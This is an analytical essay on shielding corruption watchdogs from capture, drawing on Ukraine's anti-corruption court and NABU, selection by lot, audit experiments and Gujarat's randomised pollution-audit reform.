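Evidence from outside the laboratory is similarly mixed. The economists Drazen and Ozbay cite work by Besley and Coate in which elected regulators were more likely to favor voters' wishes over those of the regulated industry. But they also cite several studies suggesting that appointed judges are of higher quality than elected ones. An oversight body that decides technical or unpopular cases may therefore lose more than it gains from elections.

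### Ukraine's foreign experts

Ukraine has tried giving outsiders a veto over the choice of judges for its High Anti-Corruption Court. The court, which opened in September 2019, tries ministers, members of parliament, judges, prosecutors and other senior officials for serious corruption, so many of the people who would normally influence the choice of its judges could end up as defendants.

The High Qualification Commission of Judges, a 16-member body, screens candidates for Ukraine's courts. In 2016 the country added a panel of Ukrainian academics, journalists and campaigners who could object to a candidate on ethical grounds, but the commission could override their objections with 11 votes. The commission ignored the panel's advice when it chose Supreme Court judges in 2017, and its choices included several judges of questionable integrity, according to *Ukraine's High Anti-Corruption Court*,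 a brief from the anti-corruption research centre U4.

Ukrainian campaigners wanted objections that the commission could not ignore. They persuaded the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to make the new court a condition of $1.9 billion in funding, and the IMF also insisted on a role for foreign experts. Parliament passed the law in June 2018.

The law created a council of six foreigners nominated by international organisations. Five organisations, including the European Union and the Council of Europe, submitted a joint list of 12 names so that the commission could not favour one organisation's nominees. The commission still picked the six from that list, and some critics complained that it chose the weaker candidates.

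The experts received a file on each candidate, with declarations of income and property and notes from anti-corruption investigators. If at least three of them doubted a candidate's integrity, they could call a joint meeting with the commission. Each of the 22 people at the meeting was supposed to vote for the candidate only if they had no reasonable doubt. This is the reverse of a criminal trial, where doubt helps the accused.

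Under what U4 calls a "3+9 formula", a candidate needed at least 12 votes, with at least three from the six foreigners and nine from the commission. Four foreigners could therefore block any candidate, but all six could not appoint one on their own.

A veto of this kind is safer than a power to appoint. A target who bribed the foreign experts could keep them from vetoing an ally, but the ally would still need the commission's support. If the target controlled only the commission, the experts could still veto the ally.

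A second screen also catches some of the people the first one missed. In the earlier example, one round of screening left 26% of the shortlist exposed. A second round of the same quality would reduce this to about 13% if the two rounds made independent mistakes. Foreign screeners help here because they have few local friends or career prospects to protect. The gain would be much smaller if both groups of screeners relied on the same misleading file.

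### Who got through

The first experts had only 30 days in Kyiv. None spoke Ukrainian, and they knew little about the country, so they relied heavily on a support office of lawyers and interpreters, and on background checks by Ukrainian civil society groups. Ukrinform's *International experts initiate veto on eight candidates for Ukraine's Anti-Corruption Court* reports that they challenged their first eight candidates on 4 January 2019.

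By the end of the month they had called in 49 of the 113 remaining candidates. The joint meetings eliminated 39 of them over doubts about their integrity, and sources of wealth were a central part of the file. Three more withdrew, leaving 71, of whom 38 became judges. U4 reports that most of the 38 are regarded as honourable and competent, though civil society groups had concerns about eight.

Later rounds were stricter. Andrii Borovyk of Transparency International Ukraine writes that a competition launched in 2023 filled only two of 25 vacancies. In the next, 205 people applied for 23 posts and 73 passed the exams. This time the foreign experts sent all 73 to joint sessions, which the organisers broadcast live in February and March 2026. Only 22 passed, according to the High Qualification Commission of Judges of Ukraine's *Competition for the High Anti-Corruption Court* (2026).

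The panel asked mostly about money. A month before the competition, one candidate had bought an Aston Martin for 14 million hryvnias, far more than her declared income. She called the car a way of storing cash. Others had to explain why they had closed so many drunk-driving cases or why they had travelled to Russia after 2014. These questions were not formal reasons for rejection, and Borovyk called on the panel to publish its full reasoning.

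Several judges had also searched a restricted court register for information about themselves or people close to them, the kind of search that the inspector general wanted the FBI to flag after the Hanssen case. One judge who had done so more than 100 times said he was preparing documents for job competitions, and the panel passed him.

During the competition, anti-corruption investigators accused another candidate, a serving judge, of soliciting a $30,000 bribe. He had told the panel that he had never personally encountered corruption. If the accusation is true, he was an exposed candidate, and an interview alone would have done little to keep him out.

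Borovyk found four of the 22 successful candidates unconvincing. By July 2026 the High Council of Justice, which reviews candidates before the president appoints them, had approved two of the four. In total, it had approved 16 of the 19 candidates before it and postponed decisions on the other three, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *HCJ approves 16 of 19 HACC competition winners*.

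### How the court has performed

The court delivered 304 verdicts against 444 people in its first six years, according to *Six Years of the High Anti-Corruption Court* by EUACI, an EU programme that supports the court. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Anti-Corruption Court is breaking the cycle of impunity* (2024) reports that 89% of rulings ended in conviction.

A high conviction rate is weak evidence of honest judges, because prosecutors may bring only strong cases and settle others through plea deals. Transparency International Ukraine, which monitors the court, has urged its judges to check the compensation in plea deals properly and to stop parties from abusing procedure to delay cases.

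The rank of the defendants is more encouraging. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine is a state actively fighting corruption* reports that in 2023 investigators accused the head of the Supreme Court of taking a $2.7 million bribe, and that the case went to the anti-corruption court. This suggests that the court does not exist to protect powerful people. Still, nobody can say how it would have performed with judges chosen in the ordinary way, and it also had foreign money, training and public attention.

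Honest judges cannot make up for weaknesses elsewhere in the system. They can try only the cases that investigators bring, and in 2025 parliament tried to put the anti-corruption agencies under the prosecutor general. Final appeals go to the Supreme Court, whose judges did not go through the same vetting. Strict selection also leaves posts empty. Trial judges sit in panels of three, so one absence can stop a case, and delay usually helps corrupt defendants.

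### Whether foreigners should choose judges

Critics object that the foreign experts infringe Ukraine's sovereignty. U4 replies that Ukraine's own parliament authorised them and that the Ukrainian commission keeps most of the power. This reply is only partly convincing, because parliament agreed when $1.9 billion depended on its approval. But Ukrainians were the first to demand foreign experts, and they had to persuade reluctant foreign donors to support the idea. The experts can also only block candidates for judge, not choose them.

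The rights of rejected candidates are a more serious problem. Agency for Legislative Initiatives' *Decisions of Selection Commissions with the Participation of International Experts* (2026), a Ukrainian critique, covers several judicial bodies where foreigners now have a decisive vote. Candidates can challenge only one of these panels directly in court, because Ukraine's Supreme Court treats the others' decisions as steps in a process rather than final rulings, even though they are final for the candidates they eliminate.

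According to the critique, the anti-corruption court's experts explain their decisions better than some others do, but it recommends clearer grounds for appeal and an eventual review of the foreigners' casting votes. Allowing appeals on procedure would be sensible. Fully re-examining each candidate's integrity on appeal would be riskier, because it would return the final decision to the judges the system was designed to bypass.

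The veto also depends on parliament, whose members can be defendants in the court. Parliament set up the foreign council for six years and later had to vote to extend its term, as UNN's *The Council extended the term of office of the Public Council* describes. Members could use the next extension to weaken the council.

### Choosing by lot in Athens, Venice and Basel

When a fair lottery chooses the overseers, the people they will oversee cannot sway the choice with bribes or flattery. Classical Athens filled its council of 500, its juries and most public offices by lot. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, attributed to Aristotle, describes how the city also chose the people who audited its magistrates this way. Ten auditors and ten advocates checked the accounts of everyone leaving office and brought them before a jury. Ten examiners, one from each tribe, took complaints from citizens.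 A magistrate who planned to steal could not know a year ahead whom he would have to bribe.

Venice combined lots and votes to choose the people who elected its head of state, the doge. Officials drew 30 members of the Great Council by lot and then reduced them by lot to nine, who elected 40 others. Lots cut the 40 to 12, who elected 25. Two more rounds of the same kind produced the 41 men who elected the doge. The lots made it hard for a faction to know whom to bribe, while the votes gave the electors some chance to choose competent people. But only members of the Great Council took part, so the procedure protected noble families from one another without protecting anyone else.

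The University of Basel combined vetting with a lottery in 1718, after powerful families had corrupted the appointment of professors. Candidates first had to prove their qualifications. If two or three were eligible, a lottery decided between them. If there were more, the professors split by lot into three groups, each group nominated one candidate by secret vote, and a final draw chose the winner.

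This procedure inspired a modern experiment by Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, reported in *How to prevent leadership hubris?*. They divided 864 students in Zurich into groups of six and gave everyone a general-knowledge test. A third of the groups made the top scorer leader, another third drew a leader by lot from all six members, and the rest drew one by lot from the top three. The leader then chose how to divide some money. The fairest option gave each of the six members 210 points, while the most selfish gave the leader 370 and everyone else 10.

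The researchers expected that winning on merit would encourage overconfident people to abuse their power, and that a little luck would keep them humble. Among leaders who had overestimated their test scores, 11 of the 28 chosen as top scorers took one of the two selfish options, compared with 3 of the 25 drawn at random from the top three and 6 of the 17 drawn at random from everyone.

Among the other leaders, however, the pattern was reversed: 4 of the 20 top scorers chose selfishly, compared with 10 of the 23 leaders drawn from the top three. Across all leaders, between 27% and 31% chose selfishly under each of the three methods. Berger and colleagues set the other leaders aside because their theory was about overconfidence, but in an oversight body the conduct of every overseer matters. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that a lottery makes people more honest once they have power,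 and a lottery is useful mainly because it changes who gets that power.

### Whom to include in the draw

A lottery helps only if candidates can't choose whether to enter, because a fair draw picks exposed people in proportion to their share of the pool. In the worked example, 5% of eligible people were exposed, so a draw from everyone eligible would choose an exposed person 5% of the time. A draw from the volunteers would do so 44% of the time.

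Refusals can bring that choice back. Suppose the organisers draw names from everyone eligible until somebody accepts. If only 2% of ordinary people and 30% of exposed people would accept, the person who does has the same 44% chance of being exposed. If better pay or a sense of duty raised those figures to 50% and 60%, the chance would fall to about 6%. Some countries prevent refusals for juries by making service compulsory, but few people would accept being compelled to spend several years as an inspector, and an unwilling overseer may do very little.

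The Ethiopian game points to the same weakness. Monitors chosen by rolling a die made less effort than elected ones, probably because nobody could reward them with another term. Selection by lot therefore suits short duties better than long careers, unless someone else checks their work.

The other main drawback of drawing overseers by lot is lower competence. In Zurich, leaders who won the post by scoring highest answered about seven more questions correctly than their followers did on average. The lead was about three and a half questions for leaders drawn by lot from the top three, and about one and a half for those drawn from everyone. Organisers can limit this drawback by listing only qualified people, but that may raise the share of exposed people. If the only people qualified to audit an industry have spent their careers in it, more than 5% of them may have something to hide.

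For many powerful posts, the best compromise is to vet a shortlist and then pick from it at random. Vetting removes incompetent and obviously compromised candidates, and the random draw makes a place on the list less valuable. An exposed candidate who would spend up to $80,000 to secure the post would spend at most $16,000 for a one-in-five chance of getting it. Inviting qualified people who have not applied would also help, because in the worked example a random draw from vetted volunteers would still pick an exposed person 26% of the time.

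The shortlist then becomes the obvious target. A minister who controls it can fill it with allies and use a public lottery to make the result look fair. An outside panel with a veto, like Ukraine's, could guard against that. A lottery also needs more good candidates than posts. In Ukraine in 2026, only 22 candidates remained for 23 vacancies, too few for a draw.

Voters may also dislike leaving important posts to chance. The Swiss rejected a proposal to choose their federal judges by lot from a vetted list, a result that Osterloh and Frey (2022) regret in *Wie wichtig sind Manager für den Firmenerfolg*. An oversight body that expects resistance could start by filling temporary posts by lot, such as seats on a panel that reviews closed cases.

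| Method | Who can bias it | Main cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment by the executive or legislature | The politicians who appoint, and anyone with influence over them | Leniency towards the appointers and their party | Bodies whose targets do not include the appointers |
| Election | Campaign donors, parties, and targets who have votes | Campaign spending, and voters who cannot judge technical skill | Visible posts where the voters are the likely victims |
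| Panel with outside members who hold a veto | Whoever picks the outsiders, supplies their information or renews their mandate | Empty posts, and unfair rejections that are hard to appeal | Courts and agencies that investigate the national elite |
| Lot from everyone eligible | Whoever draws up the list or runs the draw | Less competence, many refusals and weaker effort | Short duties that many people can perform |
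| Lot from a vetted shortlist | Whoever controls the shortlist | Some loss of competence, and a need for spare candidates | Powerful posts with several well-qualified candidates |

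## Dividing an overseer's powers, pay and cases

Some exposed candidates will get through any selection process. In the worked example, they still made up 26% of the shortlist after screening. An oversight body therefore also needs rules that limit the harm a bad overseer can do. The most basic rule is that overseers should not decide how closely they themselves are monitored.

### Officials who set their own risk of detection

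Boly and Gillanders (2018), in *Anti-corruption policy making, discretionary power and institutional quality*, tested what happens when officials decide this. They recruited 262 people in Nairobi, mainly university students, and paired them as Official A and Official B. In each round, both officials received a salary of 1,140 points and a fund of 2,280 points for social projects. Official A could leave the fund alone or steal 760 points from it. The researchers doubled whatever remained and gave it to charity, so a theft cost the public more than Official A gained.

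The experiment had four versions with different detection rules. An official caught stealing lost the salary and the stolen points for that round. In two versions, Official A chose the detection rate, from 0% to 30% in steps of five percentage points.

| Who set the detection rate | Whom it covered | Average rate | Official A's choices that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no detection) | Nobody | 0% | 57% |
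| Official A | Official B only | 17.2% | 74% |
| Official A | Both officials | 10.5% | 74% |
| The researchers | Both officials | 30% | 60% |

Officials chose a much lower rate when it applied to themselves. Even those who stole nothing in a given round chose 12.6% on average when the rate covered them and 16.5% when it did not. Hardly anyone was honest in every round, and Boly and Gillanders suspect that people who steal some of the time feel lenient towards theft even when they aren't stealing.

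The group that faced no risk of detection stole slightly less than the group that faced a 30% risk (57% against 60%), though the difference is not statistically significant. If fear of detection were all that kept officials honest, the first group should have stolen more. Boly and Gillanders suggest that being watched may weaken people's own wish to behave well, and that the penalty may have seemed small.

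The penalty was too small to make theft unprofitable. At a detection rate of 30%, an official who stole could expect 0.7 × 1,900 = 1,330 points, against 1,140 for staying honest. Boly and Gillanders put the break-even rate at 25%, but they assumed the stolen amount was a third of the salary, when it was a third of the fund. With the actual amounts, theft was profitable at any detection rate below 40%, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a serious threat of punishment would do.

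Official A's own risk of detection doesn't explain the gap between 57% and 74%, because Official A faced no risk in either the version without detection or the version where the rate covered only Official B. The main difference was the power to set a rate for somebody else. Boly and Gillanders think that having this power may have made people more self-interested. That is possible, but each version had only about 32 people in the role of Official A.

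The finding that people go easy on themselves is firmer, and an oversight body can act on it. Someone outside the body, such as a court or a national auditor, should set how often the body's staff are inspected. Boly and Gillanders consider a different remedy, which is to let rule-makers exempt themselves, at least for a time, because they then write stricter rules for everyone else. This might make sense for a parliament that would otherwise pass no anti-corruption law. In an oversight body, the exemption would protect overseers who joined to shield themselves from scrutiny.

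### The price of an honest report

Overseers also need a reason to report what they find. The economist Jean Tirole studied this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985). He imagined an owner who cannot watch a worker directly and hires a supervisor, such as an engineer who checks a sample of the worker's output for faults.

If the owner can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, a fixed salary is enough to get honest reports, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. A fixed salary is no longer enough if the worker can secretly reward the engineer with cash, a favour or a job, because the engineer then loses nothing by hiding faults and gains the reward.

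In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) calculated what it takes to outbid such an offer. In their model, a regulator sometimes finds proof that a firm's costs are low, which would allow the government to pay the firm less, so the firm wants the regulator to keep quiet. But a secret payment loses some of its value, because both sides risk prosecution and a favour is often worth less to the regulator than it costs the firm.

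If giving the regulator one dollar's worth of benefit costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, a firm with *S* dollars at stake can offer benefits worth at most *S*/(1 + λ). The government must pay the regulator at least that much for the proof. For example, if the firm faces a penalty of $100 and half of any bribe's value is lost in transfer, λ is 1 and the reward must be at least $50.

*Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of his work, points out that the reward is expensive when the stakes are high, because taxes have to pay for it. Laffont and Tirole proposed giving firms contracts that left them less to hide, even at some loss of efficiency. An oversight body could copy this by reducing its penalties, but that would also weaken the deterrent.

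It would do better to make each overseer's silence worth less. If there is a 60% chance that somebody else will report the wrongdoing anyway, one overseer's silence saves the target only 40 on average. After the loss in transfer, the best offer is worth 20. This goes a little beyond Laffont and Tirole's model, but it follows the same logic:

reward needed = penalty × chance that nobody else reports × share of a bribe's value that survives the transfer

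Their model also assumes that a regulator can hide evidence but not invent it, while real overseers can do both. A bounty of 50 for every finding might tempt them to accuse innocent people, or to demand money for not accusing them. Rewarding accuracy is safer than rewarding findings, although somebody then has to check the reports.

### When the overseer is the target

Laffont and Tirole's condition suggests why a regulator that regulates itself is the hardest case, although they did not discuss it. Overseers who hide their own wrongdoing don't need to bribe anyone, so no value is lost in transferring a bribe. The reward for an honest report therefore has to reach the full 100. But that reward would cancel out the penalty of 100, so the oversight body would spend the money and punish nobody.

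Recusal is much easier to adopt. It takes the decision away from the person with the most to lose by deciding honestly, and it requires no judgment about that person's character. Many courts treat it as a basic rule, yet the UN Human Rights Council still lets states vote on their own cases.

The same reasoning helps decide how widely recusal should apply. A favour between spouses or business partners loses little of its value. If it loses only 10%, the reward needed is 90, nearly as much as in the overseer's own case. Recusal should therefore extend to close family and anyone who shares the overseer's finances. For a distant former colleague, disclosure may be enough.

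A recused overseer should also lose access to the file. Kim Philby destroyed the Volkov case just by knowing about it and delaying it, without needing a vote. Recused overseers should not choose their own replacements either. If the chair of an agency steps aside and a deputy who hopes for promotion takes over, the chair probably still has influence over the case. A replacement drawn by lot from outside the chair's line of command would be more independent.

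Assigning cases at random gives some protection against ties that nobody knows about. Suppose a target has one secret ally among 20 inspectors. If the target can steer its case, the ally will get it every time, whereas a fair draw gives the ally a 5% chance. An ally who isn't drawn may still try to swap cases with a colleague or read the file, so the oversight body should require a written reason for every swap and log who opens each file.

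### Five seats instead of one

Random assignment still leaves a single overseer in charge of each case. If 26% of overseers are exposed, a single overseer is exposed 26% of the time. A panel can do better. If five members are chosen independently, the chance that exactly *k* of them are exposed is

C(5, *k*) × 0.26^*k* × 0.74^(5 − *k*)

where C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of five. Adding up the terms, exposed members form a majority about 11% of the time. But at least one member is exposed about 78% of the time, and all five are exposed only about 0.1% of the time.

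A panel is therefore very likely to include at least one exposed member, but almost certain to include at least one who isn't exposed. Its voting rules should make use of this by letting any one member open a case. Exposed members could then block a case only if they held all five seats. If opening a case took three votes, they could block it 11% of the time.

Closing a case needs a different rule. If any member could close a case alone, 78% of panels would contain an exposed member who could do so. Requiring more votes reduces this danger but makes it easier for exposed members to keep a case open, which they may want to do to harm a rival.

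| Votes needed to close a case | Chance that exposed members can close it alone | Chance that exposed members can keep it open alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 39% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 11% | 11% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 39% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 78% |

A simple majority is a reasonable compromise. A body that worries much more about buried cases than about persecution could require four votes.

The rule for opening cases also makes bribery harder. If all five members know about the wrongdoing, a target with 100 at stake has to silence every one of them, so it can offer each only 20. Half of that is lost along the way, so each member receives 10. A modest reward or some professional pride could outweigh that.

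Expanding the panel to nine members lowers the chance of an exposed majority a little more, to about 6%. But adding members raises that chance if most of the people available are exposed. If 60% are exposed, a panel of five has an exposed majority 68% of the time, so a country whose whole judiciary is corrupt can't fix the problem by having more judges hear each case.

These figures also assume that every exposed member would protect every target. Most would probably protect only themselves and their friends, so 11% is a pessimistic estimate as long as the members are independent.

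### Members who vote together

That assumption often fails. Suppose the same minister fills three of the five seats, and there is a 26% chance that all three members are exposed and a 74% chance that all three are honest. Three members are a majority, so the panel fails 26% of the time, as often as a single overseer would. The chance that no honest member is left to open a case rises from 0.1% to about 1.8%. If the minister fills all five seats in this way, that chance also becomes 26%, so the four extra members add no protection.

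Honest members can also act as a bloc. They may all rely on the same misleading briefing or defer to a forceful chair, much as AI monitors may all make the same mistake. This matters more for error than for bribery, but a target that controls the briefing can exploit it.

Splitting appointments between several institutions would help, as would filling some seats by lot. Members could also write down their views before they discuss a case, so that the chair doesn't settle it by speaking first. Giving each political party its own seats is riskier. It prevents one party from taking the whole panel, but two parties can agree to close cases against each other. A panel should therefore publish its reasons for closing a case whenever it can do so without harming witnesses or innocent people.

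### Too many cases, or too few

If any one member can open a case, some members will open bad ones. They may be overzealous or want publicity, or they may be vulnerable themselves and want to hurt a rival. An innocent target then has to hire lawyers and endure suspicion, and the staff have less time to investigate real wrongdoing.

How much this matters depends on what opening a case involves. Suppose a short preliminary inquiry costs $10,000 and a missed fraud costs the public $500,000. Such inquiries are worthwhile if more than one in fifty finds a fraud. If opening a case means a public announcement and frozen bank accounts, it does much more harm, and leaving the decision to one person would be unreasonable.

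One member's signature should therefore be enough to open a brief, confidential inquiry, but not to authorize a search or a public accusation. After perhaps a month, the panel would vote on whether to close the case. A member who had already opened several fruitless cases could need a colleague's support to open another. A strict annual limit on the cases each member may open would be a mistake, because a target could wait until the honest members had reached theirs.

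The opposite problem gets less attention. Because investigations take time, members may leave them to one another. Suppose an inquiry would take one member six days of work, and each of the five members thinks the result is worth four days of their own work. The panel would gain 20 days' worth of value for six days of work, but the member who did the work would be two days worse off.

Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, analysed a similar situation in which two legislators want the same thing from a government agency. Each can pay for an audit, and both see the results. For some audit costs, they audit less than would be best for them jointly. Better audits can make this worse, because each legislator has more reason to wait for the other's.

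Legislators in his model also get some private benefit from auditing, such as favourable publicity. In practice this probably draws overseers towards scandals that make good headlines, and away from dull cases that matter more. To avoid this, a panel could randomly assign each complaint to a named member. That member would have to open a case or sign a statement explaining why not, and any other member could still open one.

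### The auditors of Gujarat

A large trial in India tested several of these ideas together. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit yearly audits. An auditor visits the factory three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the state pollution board. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports high pollution may lose a customer.

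The rules contained some safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, they could lose it for filing false reports, and no audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards had done little. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but the measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors had presumably not taken them.

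The researchers sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors had reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found 59% above it. Auditors who made up readings apparently chose numbers that were legal but not suspiciously low. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

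Duflo and colleagues ran the trial with the pollution board in 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the factories to spend two years under a new system, which assigned auditors to factories at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

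In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000. This avoids the problem with bounties, since an auditor would lose money by inventing a violation as well as by hiding one.

Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the whole improvement. An oversight body that cannot tell which of its overseers are honest can still get more honest work from them by changing who assigns and pays them.

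The factories responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones cleaned up. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate to about 0.11, so it depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. An honest report changes a target's behaviour only if somebody is likely to act on it, and Duflo and colleagues point out that the board kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, which left the others with less reason to improve.

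### Which parts of the system mattered

The trial tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, a factory could still pay its assigned auditor on the side. Auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency if they were back-checked but not randomly assigned. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements will be tempted to skip them, whether or not the factory chose the auditor.

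The trial also provides weaker evidence about individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution jumped at the new system's factories when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Towards the end of the trial, the researchers also back-checked some factories under the old system without warning. Auditors who had recently been checked in this way reported more accurately at other old-system factories, probably because they realised they might be checked there too.

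Higher pay alone would probably have achieved less. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires by Di Tella and Schargrodsky, who found that higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

The pollution board later revised its audit scheme, approving changes in 2012 and issuing a new version dated January 2015, according to 3ie, an organisation that supported the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* explains that the new guidelines require auditors to be assigned at random. A permanent scheme is harder to protect than a two-year trial, because factories have time to learn who does the back-checks and how to influence them.

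### Using back-checks well

Back-checking 20% of reports works well against routine cheating. If an inspector files ten false reports, there is only about an 11% chance (0.8^10) that none will be back-checked. But an exposed overseer may need to falsify only one report, about themselves or a friend, and there is an 80% chance that it won't be checked.

A body worried about infiltration should therefore recheck some kinds of decisions more often than others. It could recheck a few routine inspections and nearly all decisions to drop a major case. It should look especially closely at closures, because a wrongly protected target won't complain, as a wrongly accused one usually will.

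Back-checkers also need a reason to do the work properly. Landa and Le Bihan (2015), in *Oversight and Hierarchies*, modelled a chain of overseers in which each can fire the person below but must spend effort to learn what that person did. If the overseers already know whether the policy succeeded, none of them investigates. They reward success and punish failure, which the public could have done without them.

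Back-checkers who have read the original report face a similar temptation, because agreeing with it is the easiest way to finish the job. They should therefore record their own findings before seeing anyone else's. The body can also include a few cases with known answers to catch back-checkers who guess.

Adding layers of checking has mixed effects. In Landa and Le Bihan's model, a second overseer can make the first one's threats more credible, but more layers help only while the overseer at the top is uncertain enough about the outcome to investigate. Their main model also leaves out bribery. In an experiment that Boly and Gillanders cite, Makowsky and Wang found that embezzlement was worse in organisations with more tiers. One layer of back-checks by outsiders is probably a better use of resources than several more layers of managers.

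### Rotation and second signatures

Many organisations rotate staff regularly to try to prevent corruption. Tirole's work gives a good reason for this. Nobody can go to court over a broken promise to pay a bribe, so secret deals rely on trust, which is easier to build in a long relationship. According to Boly and Gillanders, staff rotation made bribery less frequent in an experiment by Abbink (2004).

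But rotation can fail if those being overseen choose their next overseer. Gujarat's old rules made factories change audit firms after three years, yet false reports were still common because each factory chose its next auditor. Rotation also does little to stop infiltrators from helping a target, since they were already loyal to it when they arrived. It can still expose them later, when a successor takes over their files and wonders why they didn't pursue an obvious lead.

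Frequent rotation limits how much expertise inspectors can build. An inspector who needs a year to understand a large bank and moves on after two has spent half the posting learning. Long postings with unpredictable back-checks may work better for technical jobs, while frequent rotation suits simpler inspections.

Another common safeguard requires two officials to approve a decision, but Schikora (2011) found in an experiment that this "four-eyes principle" increased corruption. One would expect a considerable reduction, because if 26% of officials are exposed and the pairs are independent, both officials will be exposed only about 7% of the time.

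Several things could explain the result. Two people who share the blame may each feel less guilty than if they had acted alone. Each may assume that the other would object to anything really wrong. A colleague willing to take the money can also make doing so seem normal, or talk a hesitant partner into it. The 7% figure doesn't account for any of these effects because it was calculated as if the two officials decided independently.

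One experiment is not enough reason to abandon second signatures, and its results may not apply well to officials who work apart. It does suggest keeping the two signers apart where possible. The body could draw the second official by lot for each case and have that person reach a decision before learning the first official's name or view. The two would then have little opportunity to make a deal or reassure each other. Reviewing every file this way would be slow, but the method would be practical for decisions to close the largest cases.

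## Protecting a working body from the people it investigates

Panels, random assignment and back-checks protect an oversight body only while nobody can rewrite the rules that require them. A government that fears an investigation can change who controls the cases without removing any investigators. Governments are most tempted to do this when the body works well, because investigators who find nothing don't threaten them.

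### Ukraine in July 2025

Two Ukrainian agencies handle high-level corruption. The National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) investigates, and the Specialized Anti-Corruption Prosecutor's Office (SAPO) prosecutes NABU's cases in the anti-corruption court. Foreign experts help vet the court's judges. The heads of both agencies are chosen through open competitions. The prosecutor general, who runs the rest of the prosecution service, is a political appointee.

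By the summer of 2025 the agencies were investigating people close to President Volodymyr Zelensky. In June NABU charged Oleksii Chernyshov, a deputy prime minister and friend of the Zelensky family, over an alleged land grab. *Ukraine*, an analysis by the Warsaw think tank OSW, describes a July inquiry involving another deputy prime minister, Olha Stefanishyna. It also cites media reports that NABU was preparing charges against Timur Mindich, a co-owner of Zelensky's former television production company.

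On 7 July the government refused to appoint a NABU detective, Oleksandr Tsyvinskyi, as head of the Bureau of Economic Security. A selection commission had chosen him, and the law gave ministers no power to reject its choice. The ministers cited security concerns because his father lives in Russia.

On 20 July the Security Service and the prosecutor general's office charged a fugitive politician, Fedir Khrystenko, with treason, alleging that he had spread Russian influence inside NABU. The next day those two bodies and the State Bureau of Investigation carried out at least 70 searches of NABU employees, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *Key questions regarding cases against NABU employees* (2025). They detained two detectives over alleged Russian ties and accused three others over traffic accidents. The Security Service also began inspecting how SAPO handled state secrets.

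On 22 July parliament took up bill 12414, which originally dealt with people who disappear near the front line. Lawmakers added clauses about NABU and SAPO that day, a committee recommended an immediate vote, and the bill passed by 263 votes to 13. Zelensky signed it the same day, citing the need to fight Russian infiltration.

Human Rights Watch (2025) set out what the law gave the prosecutor general:

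- He could move a NABU case to another agency if he judged the investigation ineffective. The criminal procedure code had previously forbidden such transfers.
- He could demand the file of any SAPO case and hand it to a prosecutor outside SAPO.
- He could give SAPO's prosecutors direct orders.
- Only he could bring corruption charges against the highest officials, a power SAPO's head had also held.

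Ruslan Kravchenko, Ukraine's prosecutor general since June, was widely seen as loyal to the president. Access to the files would have let him warn a suspect, and the power to move cases would have let him effectively end one without formally closing it.

Thousands of people protested in Kyiv, Lviv, Odesa and other cities that evening and the next day, in the first widespread demonstrations against the government since Russia's full-scale invasion. OSW reported in a second analysis that the European Union had warned Ukraine it could lose loans funded by interest on frozen Russian assets, and that the IMF had warned it might withhold $4.8 billion. On 31 July parliament voted 331 to none to reverse most of the changes, using a bill that NABU and SAPO staff had helped to draft, and Zelensky signed it the same day.

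### What the reversal left out

The protesters had marched for NABU and SAPO, and the new law restored the independence of those two agencies. It did much less for ordinary prosecutors. According to *NABU Saved but Prosecution Not*, by the Agency for Legislative Initiatives, the prosecutor general can still call in any other prosecutor's case, which stops work on it, and give orders to the investigator without telling the prosecutor in charge. During martial law he can also fill senior posts without a competition. Yet competitions were still possible during the war, as about 300 prosecutors had joined through them since 2022.

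The prosecutor general can also remove prosecutors by reorganising their department and offering them a job they are sure to refuse. Serhiy Gorbatuk, a former senior prosecutor, told The Kyiv Independent (*Zelensky restores anti-corruption agencies’ independence*, 2025) that reorganisation had always been the main way to punish disloyal colleagues, and that prosecutors had never been independent in practice. He still thought the law made matters worse, because it gave the prosecutor general more powers and set no limits on them.

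### The cases that followed

NABU used its restored powers quickly. According to NABU, the two agencies named 103 suspects in the second half of 2025, including 12 top officials. In November they revealed Operation Midas, an investigation into alleged kickbacks of 10–15% on contracts at Energoatom, the state nuclear company. Mindich, the alleged ringleader, left the country shortly before NABU charged him. Zelensky's chief of staff, Andriy Yermak, resigned after detectives searched his home.

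In May 2026 NABU charged Yermak with laundering money through a luxury housing development (Jędrysiak, *Ukraine*, 2026). Yermak denies it. In August the agencies charged Iryna Mudra, a deputy head of the president's office.

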